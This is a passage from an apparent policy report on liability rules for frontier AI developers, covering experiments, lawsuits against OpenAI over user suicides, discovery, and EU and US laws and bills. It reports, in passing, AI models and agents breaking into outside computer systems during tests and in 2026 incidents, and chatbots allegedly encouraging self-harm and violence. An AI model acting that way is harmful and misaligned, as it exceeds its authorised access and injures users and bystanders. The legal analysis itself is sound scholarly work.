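Angelova and colleagues also tested whether injurers take less care when they cannot pay for the whole loss. Half of the players faced a possible loss of 50 units and never had more than 40. They paid for safety about as often as the players who could pay in full: 64% compared with 68% under strict liability, and 72% compared with 69% under negligence.

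This result offers limited reassurance because the shortfall was mild. Players always had at least 35 units, or 70% of the loss. According to the model, players should stop paying for safety only if they have less than 25 units under strict liability or less than 20 under negligence. The experiment included no players that poor, so it could not show whether negligence works better for them. Ramakrishnan's developer, by comparison, has $5 billion in assets and could pay only 2.5% of the harm from a $200 billion accident.

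Jacob, Lambert and Garcia, in *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, did find that limited assets led players to invest too little in safety. This suggests that the result in Jena depended on how much the players could afford. Their experiment had two firms that jointly caused harm and compared two ways of dividing the damages, so it does not help in choosing between strict liability and negligence. Which division worked better depended on the firms' relative solvency.

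Frontier developers also have to decide on precautions without knowing how likely an accident is. In the French experiment, this uncertainty led strictly liable players without insurance to spend more, raising the share of excessive choices from 51% to 69%. In two other experiments, it led to lower spending. In *The Effect of Ambiguity on Risk Management Choices* (2015), people without insurance invested more in precautions when they knew the probability of a loss than when they did not. Lampach, Boun My and Spaeter (2016), in *Risk, Ambiguity and Efficient Liability Rules*, studied strictly liable firms that could pay to make a technological disaster less likely. Investment was high on average when liability was limited and players knew the risk, but lower when the probability was unclear.

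The type of precaution may explain part of the disagreement, though the experiments did not test this directly. In Pannequin and Ropaul's experiment, players could only reduce the damage from an accident, which helps however likely the accident is. Lampach and colleagues' players could only make an accident less likely, and someone who does not know the probability may doubt that spending money will change it. If that explanation is right, uncertainty would reduce investment in preventing accidents, such as safety training, more than investment in containing the damage afterwards.

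### From students to AI companies

McAdams notes that experiments are good at testing a theory because random assignment rules out other explanations, but that the results may not carry over to other people and settings. McAdams cites an experiment in which heavier punishments deterred students more, while prisoners responded more to a higher chance of punishment. Companies differ from individuals because they include managers, lawyers, shareholders and employees with different interests. Hidden care inside a company depends partly on whether staff do what managers want, which these games did not test because they included no staff.

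Accidents in the games were also common, happening half the time in Prague and 10% of the time in the version near Paris with a known probability. Even in Jena, a player who never paid for safety had about a 23% chance of causing at least one accident in five periods. The experiments therefore give little indication of whether people facing a catastrophe with odds of one in a thousand per year would ignore it or overspend out of fear.

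The findings about information seem most likely to carry over to companies. Injurers readily follow a clear and correct standard when someone reliably checks compliance, and they do more harm when the law often fails to catch them. Neither finding depends on students being especially generous or bad at arithmetic. A profit-seeking company might respond to weak enforcement more strongly than the students did, because it would be less troubled by leaving victims uncompensated.

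### What field data can and cannot measure

Field studies avoid these problems by looking at real companies. Researchers can count toxic spills or lawsuits, but they usually cannot observe a company's unrecorded precautions any better than a court can. Angelova and colleagues used a laboratory for this reason.

As of 2013, Angelova and colleagues had found only a few econometric studies of environmental liability and knew of no study that compared how well the different liability rules worked. The economists Anna Alberini and David Austin had examined why American states adopted strict liability, how well it dealt with toxic spills, and how firms escaped it. If a state adopted strict liability where victims had rarely won before, any drop in spills might come from having more liability of any kind rather than from strict liability in particular.

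None of these studies observed AI developers. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law can push AI companies towards stronger testing and controls, much as it has in computer security. This is an informed opinion, and Calo offered no measurements to support it. Comparing the two rules directly would require some developers to be under strict liability and others under negligence, but American law currently applies negligence to nearly all of them.

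Even if different states adopted different rules, accidents might be too rare for researchers to tell which worked better. Suppose each release had a 12% chance of causing an accident under negligence and a 6% chance under strict liability, as in the running example. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 350 releases under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the chances were 1% and 0.5%, they would need about 4,700 under each. They would actually need more, because releases from the same company tend to share strengths and flaws. A handful of frontier developers would take a very long time to produce that many independent releases.

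Researchers could learn faster by studying precautions and near misses. An outside evaluator with access to a developer's systems and staff, such as METR, could record how often reviewers dismissed warnings or how much time they had to check them. Recording this before and after a change in the law would measure some of the care that courts cannot see. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of the law from other changes over the same period, including changes to the models.

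## Lawsuits against AI developers and what courts can learn about safety work

An outside evaluator such as METR sees a developer's safety work only if the developer agrees, but a plaintiff's lawyer can use discovery to get evidence of it without that agreement. In discovery, which takes place before the trial of an American civil case, each side can demand the other's documents and question its employees under oath. This may reveal care that was recorded in an email or a test plan. The running example took the chance that a court detects a missing precaution as given, and the first lawsuits against AI developers offer some idea of what might raise or lower it.

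### The case against OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam took his own life. Adam had talked to ChatGPT about suicide for months, and his parents allege that it encouraged him and gave him practical help. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) includes two claims of strict product liability and two of negligence. If the court treats ChatGPT as a product, the Raines might win without proving that OpenAI was careless.

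The Raines base their claim of carelessness partly on how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Their complaint, quoted by Ramakrishnan, alleges that Altman moved the launch up to 13 May 2024 to beat Google by a day. They allege that this left one week for safety tests that OpenAI had planned to spread over months, and that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. At least six later complaints make similar allegations. One of them, over a man who killed his mother, also alleges that Microsoft approved the release through a joint safety board despite knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

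Some of the alleged objections come from insiders. Tech Justice Law, which also represents the Raines, quotes an employee in its *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) as admitting, "We basically failed at the process." The complaint also quotes a warning by OpenAI's top safety researchers that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

A second set of allegations concerns monitoring. According to the *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's automated system scored every message and flagged 377 for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. ChatGPT had also stored Adam's age, which was 16. The Raines say ChatGPT kept the conversations going anyway.

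OpenAI denies that it was careless. In its November 2025 answer, the company said it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for users' mental health, and that the model had passed. It also said Adam had a mental illness before these events, which is relevant to causation.

As far as public reports show, no court has decided which account of the testing is true. Late in 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* said the families were still finding out whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits in San Francisco on 16 October.

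Two days earlier, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia had also announced suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the eight states filed separately but share lawyers, and that their complaints contain large identical passages. The states accuse OpenAI of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Internal safety records could matter a lot to that accusation even if nobody argues about due care, because the states will want to compare what the company told the public with what it knew.

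In an older case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over her teenage son's suicide, which followed long conversations with a chatbot. In 2025, a federal trial court in Florida refused to dismiss the case and held that the chatbot was a product. The chatbot's maker and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related cases, so no jury weighed the safety work behind the chatbot.

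### What discovery can find

The Raines' main allegations concern the kinds of care that are easiest to prove. Dated records should show how long the testing lasted, and logs should show what the monitoring system flagged and when. If OpenAI compressed months of work into a week, its calendars, emails and staff testimony will probably prove it.

Discovery may still not expose most lapses. Lawyers build cases from the lapses they can find, and a reviewer who dismissed a warning too quickly leaves them little evidence, as does a team whose safety training was merely worse than it could have been. The complaints are therefore a biased sample of what goes wrong inside a developer.

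Even proof of a one-week schedule would leave the jury to decide how good that week's work was. The plaintiffs will need experts for this, and Ramakrishnan thinks they may have trouble finding any. Former employees of the frontier labs founded many of the independent organisations that test AI models and make up most of their staff. Some probably still own shares in the companies they left. These organisations also rely on the labs' goodwill for access to new models. A plaintiff could obtain every relevant document and still find nobody able and willing to explain them to a jury, in which case the court could not verify the developer's care.

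The Raines also have to connect the missing tests to Adam's death. Weil argues that this requirement is a serious weakness of negligence, since models are too opaque for anyone to trace what another month of testing would have changed. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when a plaintiff has strong evidence of carelessness. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act was careless because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury may infer that the act caused it. An earlier court went further in *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), where a ship's captain had not turned back to search for a sailor last seen more than five hours earlier. The court held the defendant liable for full damages even though no one could show that a search would have saved the man.

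The 25% detection threshold in the running example is based on the assumption that a careless developer pays for the whole accident. Rulings like Calabresi's make that assumption more realistic.

Evidence of carelessness still has some value under strict liability because causation can be uncertain under any rule, as when a troubled teenager dies after months of conversations with a chatbot. Ramakrishnan expects judges in such cases to be influenced by how badly the developer behaved, even if strict liability officially makes its behaviour irrelevant.

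To see what discovery is worth, suppose that it would reveal a missing hidden precaution 40% of the time and wrongly suggest that a careful developer had skipped it 10% of the time. In millions of dollars, taking the precaution then saves the developer

12 × 40% − 6 × 10% = 4.2,

which is more than the $3 million it costs. But if only half of the victims ever bring a claim that gets as far as discovery, the saving falls to $2.1 million and the developer skips the precaution.

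Victims may never sue, or may lose before a court examines the developer's safety work. The Raines learned about the conversations because they searched their son's devices after he died, but other families may never look. A judge may also dismiss a case at the start by ruling that the developer owed the victim no duty of care. OpenAI has asked for such a dismissal in a suit by a woman who alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If the judge agrees, the court may never examine the quality of OpenAI's safety work.

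### Whether a jury can condemn the release itself

A developer may test and monitor a model as well as anyone knows how and still release it with dangers the developer cannot remove. Weil thinks negligence law cannot address this problem. In a 2026 manuscript quoted by Ramakrishnan, Weil argues that some failures come from behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent", and that in such cases there is "no reasonable precaution that a court can say should have been taken". The developer could have kept the model off the market, but on Weil's account that is a decision about activity level, which courts do not examine.

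Ramakrishnan disputes this, arguing that careless release is at least as natural a description of releasing a model despite a substantial remaining danger. Courts have also said that some things should not be done at all. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court held in *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014) that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a stray cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there.

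Courts refuse to second-guess some choices, such as a driver's decision to take a longer road because it is prettier. Ramakrishnan attributes this to social norms that accept the ordinary risks of driving, and sees no similar norm in favour of releasing dangerous AI systems. California courts tell jurors only to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done. A developer that told jurors its model was impossible to control might invite punitive damages. Ramakrishnan looked for an AI developer that had tried this defence against a claim over a model's dangerous behaviour and found none. The developers facing such claims each said instead that they had taken reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did in its answer to the Raines' lawsuit.

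Ramakrishnan is probably right that a court may ask whether a release was reasonable, but it is less clear that courts would ask often enough to limit the number of releases. The test in *Lance* covers a drug that nobody should take, and a general-purpose model that helps millions of people would easily pass it, even if one more release did more harm than good. Weil still expects courts to stick to well-established safety practices. The missing defence isn't strong evidence either, because many of the suits so far concern chatbots talking to people in distress, a danger that developers know how to reduce. A developer whose model had escaped through an unknown software flaw would have more reason to plead that nobody could have foreseen it.

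Hidden precautions make it harder for a jury to judge whether a release was reasonable. Suppose that a release in the running example is worth $14 million to the developer and nothing to anyone else. It costs society $13 million if the developer takes both precautions, so it should go ahead, but $16 million if the developer takes only the visible one, so it should not. The jury therefore cannot tell whether the release was reasonable without knowing whether the developer took the hidden precaution, which it cannot establish. A strictly liable developer would take both precautions and release the model, and no jury would have to judge either decision.

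### Whether negligence brings more to light

Having to prove fault may also have a benefit that the accident model leaves out. *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (Jacob and Shapira, 2022) begins with a puzzle from the 1990s, when doctors' organisations in several countries lobbied to replace negligence with strict liability for medical malpractice, even though doctors seemed likely to lose more cases under it. Insurance usually paid the damages but could not restore a doctor's reputation. Future patients learn from a finding of negligence that a doctor falls short of the profession's standards, while under strict liability they learn only that a patient came to harm.

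Jacob and Shapira stress that bad news hurts a company only if it comes out, reaches enough people, comes from a source they trust, and persuades them that the company was to blame. Litigation over fault can help meet each of these conditions. Customers may then leave, employees may ask for more money, and regulators may pay attention. In the standard model, only strict liability discourages a careful-looking company from doing too much of a risky activity. Jacob and Shapira argue that negligence can do so too, because fewer people want to buy from a company that a court has exposed.

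In the running example, this effect could make up for poor evidence. Suppose courts detect a missing hidden precaution only 15% of the time and never blame a careful developer. The precaution then saves $1.8 million in damages, too little to justify its cost. If exposure would also cost the developer $67 million in lost business, the saving rises to just over $3 million and the precaution becomes worth taking.

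The argument works best when the people who hear the news are the people at risk. A patient has a strong reason to avoid a careless surgeon. A company that buys access to an AI model has much less reason to switch because the model broke into a stranger's computers during a test, especially if the model is otherwise the best available. Settlements can also stop information from coming out, so Jacob and Shapira want judges to consider the public value of what a case has uncovered before enforcing a secret settlement.

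Ramakrishnan accepts that the argument has force but doubts that plaintiffs would stop looking for evidence of fault if they no longer had to prove it. Punitive damages depend on how badly the defendant behaved, and in practice so do awards for pain and suffering. The Raines describe the rushed testing in detail even though they also claim strict liability.

That example proves less than it seems to, because the Raines could hardly have relied on strict liability alone while courts were still undecided about whether ChatGPT is a product. Nobody knows how much families would spend on finding evidence of carelessness if they were sure of winning without it, and any guess would be useless until some state adopts the stricter rule and plaintiffs use it.

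Ramakrishnan also objects on moral grounds that someone with a very strong claim should not have to go through a longer and riskier lawsuit so that the public can learn more about the defendant. State attorneys general are better placed to take on that burden, since informing the public is closer to their job.

### Why a developer might prefer not to know

The documents that lawyers want exist only if someone at the company wrote them. Ramakrishnan worries that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from studying their models' risks and from recording or sharing what they find. Diligent testing can help a company show that it took reasonable care. But a report that a model is dangerous can also help victims prove that the model caused their injuries, and it shows that the company knew of the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages. Makers of chemicals and cars have the same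 incentive to avoid documenting risks, but regulators can require them to test their products or investigate them if they do not. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable regime for AI.

The monitoring in the Raine case shows how this could happen. The Raines can cite 377 flagged messages only because OpenAI's system was checking for signs of self-harm. Without those checks, there would have been less evidence against the company, but the Raines could then have argued that a reasonable developer would have monitored its users' conversations. A negligence rule at least penalises a developer for omitting a precaution when the omission is easy to see.

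Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would partly solve the problem at best. It would make carelessness irrelevant to whether a developer is liable, but evidence of bad behaviour would still increase the damages. It could also make the problem worse, because a strictly liable developer has more to lose from evidence that its model causes harm.

Suppose victims can prove causation after 40% of accidents, but a free internal study would produce enough evidence to raise that share to 90%. As before, a court applying negligence can see only one of the two precautions.

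| | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Precautions without the study | Neither | Visible only |
| Developer's expected cost without the study | $8m | $4m |
| Precautions with the study | Both | Visible only |
| Developer's expected cost with the study | $12.4m | $4m |
| Social cost without the study | $20m | $16m |
| Social cost with the study | $13m | $16m |

A strictly liable developer would pay up to $4.4 million to avoid a study that would save society $7 million. Under negligence, the developer has no reason to avoid the study, because it has met the court's standard and owes nothing however good the evidence of causation becomes. Strict liability with the study gives the best result in the table, but the developer will not produce the study voluntarily.

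This differs from the earlier finding that a strictly liable developer does the right amount of research. In that case, research helped the developer choose precautions but did not change what victims could prove. In practice, research often affects both the choice of precautions and what victims can prove.

The choice of how to release a model raises the same issue. A developer can let customers use a model through its own servers, which log their requests, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Ramakrishnan points out that if a model's weights are public, victims of a cyberattack will find it much harder to show that the attackers used that model. Suppose server access carries a 6% chance of a $100 million attack, which victims could trace to the model 90% of the time, while publishing the weights carries a 12% chance of such an attack, traceable 20% of the time. Under strict liability,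 the developer expects to pay $5.4 million if it keeps the weights private and $2.4 million if it publishes them, so the more dangerous release costs it less. Under negligence, if the court would consider publication careless and server access careful, the developer expects to pay $2.4 million if it publishes the weights and nothing if it keeps them private.

Negligence is worse than strict liability at encouraging developers to keep other kinds of records. Suppose an engineer complains in a message that nobody has time to read the alerts. Under negligence, that message could decide the case. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the accident anyway, and the message matters only if the victim seeks extra damages. Managers who fear negligence suits therefore have more reason to discourage people from writing such things down. These records would help courts verify care they can't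 otherwise observe, and courts need them most under negligence.

Ramakrishnan likewise concludes that the problem is worse under strict liability in one respect and under negligence in another. Legislatures could raise the damages when a developer failed to find and disclose an incident itself, or when it had not hired independent investigators. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would be enough. But companies do not always follow their narrow interests. Anthropic, for example, published its account of the PyPI break-in even though the victims it had reached had noticed nothing.

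### Treating a malfunction as evidence of fault

Ramakrishnan proposes a "behavioral malfunction doctrine" for victims who cannot prove what happened inside the company. Normally a judge will not let a negligence claim go to the jury without some evidence that the defendant was careless. Under this doctrine, a plaintiff could meet that requirement by showing that the model had behaved in a clearly flawed way. The jury would then be allowed, but not required, to find the developer careless, even without expert testimony or internal documents. A stronger version would make the developer prove that it had been careful.

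The idea extends the old rule of *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself", which lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident that usually happens because someone was careless. To recognise a malfunction, a court could ask whether the behaviour would have been a crime or an intentional wrong if a person had done it, whether it broke a clear public expectation about safety, or whether the model had acted against the developer's own specific intentions. Encouraging a teenager to kill himself would count under either of the first two tests. If a California court adopted the doctrine, the Raines could reach a jury without proving anything about the week of testing.

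The doctrine would also help victims whom product liability does not cover. Anthropic was not selling anything when its model broke into the security company's systems, so product liability would probably not apply. But breaking into a computer system is a crime when a person does it, so the model's behaviour would count as a malfunction.

The security company would still face the rule that limits negligence claims for economic loss. Ramakrishnan wants courts to recognise a separate duty to take care to prevent AI agents from doing things that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if people did them. *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023) provides some precedent. In that case, New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded outsiders. The loss was purely financial, but the bank knew or should have known that this employee was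 likely to commit fraud.

The malfunction doctrine moves negligence towards strict liability. Suppose every accident in the running example is a malfunction and nobody has any evidence about the hidden precaution. If juries infer carelessness after 80% of accidents, regardless of what the developer did, the precaution saves the developer $4.8 million and is worth taking. If juries infer it after every accident, the developer is in effect strictly liable.

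The stronger version can give developers even more reason to be careful. Suppose a developer that took the hidden precaution can prove it half the time, and one that skipped it can never prove otherwise. The precaution then saves $9 million. The developer also has a reason to keep good records of its care, which it may not have under ordinary negligence.

The doctrine that brings these gains will make some careful developers lose cases they ought to win. Ramakrishnan also concedes that plaintiffs who can rely on the malfunction alone have less reason to uncover how the developer works, so the doctrine loses part of the benefit that Jacob and Shapira claim for negligence.

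### Harms that look like ordinary use

The doctrine does not help when the model did roughly what it was supposed to do. Ramakrishnan imagines a chatbot that suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, after which the patient dies, and a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Neither has malfunctioned in an obvious way. Ramakrishnan thinks developers should not be automatically liable in such cases, because that might lead them to withdraw services that help many other people.

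But here too, developers can skimp on care that courts cannot observe. A diagnosis may be wrong because the disease is hard to recognise, or because the developer hardly tested the model on patients of that kind. The answer on the screen looks the same either way, so the family would have to go back to the developer's documents and find an expert to interpret them.

Suppose only 40% of the accidents in the running example look like malfunctions, whether or not the developer takes the hidden precaution. Even if juries infer carelessness from all of these accidents, if nobody can prove carelessness in the others, the precaution saves the developer only $2.4 million. The developer skips it, although it would prevent $6 million of harm.

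The two sides will often disagree about which kind of case they are in. In the Florida State suit, the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman, which sounds like a malfunction. OpenAI replies that it could not have known the gunman's plans, which fits better with a user who asked ordinary questions for a terrible purpose. Developers would also have a reason to move their safety staff from work on plausible mistakes to work on behaviour that jurors find shocking, even if the mistakes hurt more people.

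## Statutes and bills that change what a court must know about care

Legislators can change what a victim must prove without waiting for judges to do so. Some laws and bills make the developer's care irrelevant, or nearly so. Others keep fault as a requirement but make it easier to prove. A few require developers to publish their safety plans, report incidents or allow audits, without giving victims a new claim.

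| Law or bill | Who must pay or comply | What a victim must prove about care | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including software | Nothing, but the product must be defective | Applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
| New Jersey A5607 | Chatbot providers | Nothing | In committee in the state Assembly |
| CLAIM Act | Developers of AI agents | Nothing | Discussion draft |
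| EU AI Liability Directive | Providers and users of AI systems | Fault, with help from presumptions | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers and deployers | Lack of reasonable care in design or warnings | In committee in the US Senate |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents that hack | Lack of reasonable safeguards | Proposed in the US Senate, not passed |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | No new claim | In force since January 2026 |
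| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | No new claim | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | No new claim | Takes effect at the start of 2027, audits from 2028 |

Bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. New Jersey's legislature has until January 2028.

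### Liability for a defective product

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive replaces a 1985 law and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The victim must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. They do not have to prove that the developer was careless.

The directive works through national legislation, which member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass. Victims cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, so in a country that misses the deadline they would have to rely on the older national law. Judges must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

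A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people will foreseeably use it and whether it can keep learning after release. A model can be defective no matter how hard its developer worked, but an accident alone does not prove a defect. Suppose courts found a defect after the same share of accidents whether or not the developer took the hidden precaution. The developer in the running example would then take the precaution only if that share was above half.

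Several rules in the directive should raise that share. A court presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect is likely. The presumption for obvious malfunctions resembles the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan wants American judges to adopt, except that a developer cannot rebut it by proving care and has to show that the product was safe enough.

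The directive also lets a victim with a plausible case ask the court to order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer refuses, the court presumes a defect. This removes the advantage of hiding a damaging record, but a developer can still benefit from never creating one.

A developer's main remaining defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available when the product went on the market or while it remained under the developer's control. Courts judge this by the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a developer gains nothing by investigating less. But the defence might protect a developer whose model failed in a way that current science cannot predict, and Weil thinks negligence law is least useful for those failures. National legislatures can remove the defence, within limits.

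The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. Only human beings can claim, so the security company in the PyPI accident would get nothing under the directive. Its claim would also fail because its losses were commercial and Anthropic had not put the test run on the market.

A family like the Raines would be closer to what the directive covers, but they might face an argument about whether the harm came from software or from information. In *VI v KRONE* (2021), decided under the 1985 law, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the revised directive likewise does not count information as a product.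 A chatbot that gives a wrong dose is software producing information, so courts will have to decide whether to treat the error as a defect in the software or as wrong information.

### Liability despite all reasonable care

New Jersey's A5607 would give chatbot providers a duty to ensure that using their chatbots does not injure a user, according to *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard* (Giella, 2026). A victim would not have to go through the defect test in the same way, and a provider could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care in design and distribution. The bill covers both general-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Claude, and companion chatbots, and it applies to businesses that develop or distribute them. Users could sue over violations for actual damages, legal fees and costs, and the state could seek $5,000 per violation.

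For harm to users, this comes close to the strict liability in the running example, where the developer takes both precautions. But bystanders, such as someone hacked by an AI agent, would still have to prove negligence, even though the accident model suggests that strict liability matters more for them than for users.

The bill's privacy provision could weaken its liability rule, because it would generally require providers to delete chat logs after two years. Under strict liability, a user still has to prove that the chatbot caused the injury, and the log is often the best evidence. New Jersey's usual deadline for personal injury suits is two years, so the log would still exist for most adults who sue in time. But children generally have until two years after they turn 18, so the log of a child injured at 13 could be deleted years before the deadline unless the family acted early.

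The Assembly's public safety committee approved A5607 on 19 October by five votes to one, with one abstention, and the bill was waiting in the appropriations committee in mid-November. According to *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*, by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), supporters based it on a model bill by EPIC and two other campaign groups. A rival bill in the same legislature, A5090, would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain harmful conduct. Unlike A5607, it would give a defence to companies that had made reasonable efforts. A developer could prepare for A5090 by spending on efforts it can later prove.

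At the federal level, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. The bill therefore belongs with the laws that make care irrelevant. Unlike A5607, it is aimed at agents and would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The security company seems to be the kind of victim it is meant to protect. The draft is open for comment and has not begun the legislative process.

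Narrower proposals would limit strict liability to certain harms. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September that Congress should make developers and deployers strictly liable for deaths and serious physical injuries linked to AI cyber incidents (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). The Future of Life Institute's model bill would impose strict liability only on frontier developers and only for catastrophic harm. Victims would not have to prove a defect, and developers could not argue in their defense that the model acted on its own.

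Limiting strict liability to catastrophes makes it easier to defend politically, since everyday products would be unaffected. But the rule would then apply only to the accidents that developers are least able to pay for. Ramakrishnan's developer would still choose its basic safety regime under this bill. The model bill would do more if developers also had to carry insurance.

The usual objection in Washington is that new liability would slow American companies down. At the September hearing, Republican senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst both stressed the need to keep ahead of China (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026). The Trump administration objects instead that existing liability law works better than new rules would. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".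 Taken literally, that describes strict liability, but the existing law he defends mostly requires victims to prove negligence. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) notes that few precedents establish how careful AI companies have to be.

Supporters of A5607 answer that chatbots have caused suicides and other serious injuries while remaining almost entirely unregulated. Ross Barnes, an AI consultant who spoke to Newsweek, expects companies to build one version to the strictest state's standard instead of maintaining fifty, as they have done with product safety. He also warned against rules that freeze today's technology. That criticism applies less to strict liability than to most regulation, because strict liability lets developers choose their precautions.

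### Making carelessness easier to prove

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022, alongside the revised product law, to help victims who had to prove fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, a category in the EU's AI Act that includes systems used in hiring and credit decisions. If a company refused to disclose it, the court would presume that the company had breached its duty of care. Once a victim had proved a relevant fault, the court could also presume that the fault had caused the AI system's output, unless the company showed otherwise.

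The second presumption would have helped with the problem the Raines face in connecting a week of missing tests to a death. It would have helped less where courts cannot observe care, because the victim would first have had to establish fault. The disclosure rule would not have helped if nobody had recorded whether staff followed up on warnings.

In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses and several governments had argued that the AI Act and the new product law made the proposal unnecessary. Axel Voss, who was steering it through the European Parliament, replied that dropping it would leave victims with differing national fault rules. His objection holds for companies and for people with purely financial losses, who cannot use the product law.

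The closest American equivalent is the AI LEAD Act, which Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025. The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2937* (2025), requires plaintiffs suing over a design or a missing warning to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. The National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) adds that the bill allows claims for breach of warranty and strict liability, and lets plaintiffs use circumstantial evidence to prove a defect. The last provision matters most when care is hidden, because plaintiffs need fewer of the developer's internal records.

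### The Hawley and Murphy bill on hacking

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act after AI agents broke into government and company systems in the summer of 2026. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that under current law prosecutors must show that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI told its agents to attack Hugging Face, so there may be no defendant who knew those facts. Ohm told the hearing that if the published accounts said "OpenAI employee" instead of "AI agent", they would read something like a confession.

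*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes the new standards. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. Both would face civil and criminal liability, and the federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

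For developers, the bill is a negligence rule. It removes the need to prove intent, which is a large change in hacking law, but a court must still decide which safeguards were reasonable and whether the developer had them. The bill therefore belongs with those that ease proof, though intent was already becoming easier to prove. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that a company could plead ignorance after the first such incident but not after the third or fourth. If so, frontier developers already know what their agents can do, and cases under the bill would depend on the quality of their safeguards.

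Hawley's plan, as originally announced, would have set a harder test. Roll Call reported that it would make companies liable for reckless design, and recklessness usually means ignoring a danger one knows about. A developer that gave its staff too little time to read alerts might be careless without being reckless.

Criminal liability adds a difficulty because prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In the earlier example of three kinds of evidence, damaging evidence was five times as likely if the hidden precaution was missing, and an accident was twice as likely. If taking and skipping the precaution were equally likely before considering this evidence, the two together make the odds ten to one that the developer skipped it. Those odds would comfortably win a civil case, but a criminal jury might acquit because there would still be one chance in eleven that the developer had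 been careful.

The bill could still help the security company considerably. The current act allows victims of hacking to sue for economic losses, which ordinary negligence law often does not. But the act bars suits over negligent software design, so a new duty on developers would have to override that bar before victims could sue under it.

Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, doubts that amending the act is the right approach, because such laws are meant to be technology-neutral. Hawley responds that an agent is a product and that people who make one recklessly should be held responsible for the damage. Murphy wants executives to risk prison. According to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, the senators also argue that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks. That is likely for safeguards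 an investigator can check, such as blocking a test machine's internet access, but less likely for other safeguards.

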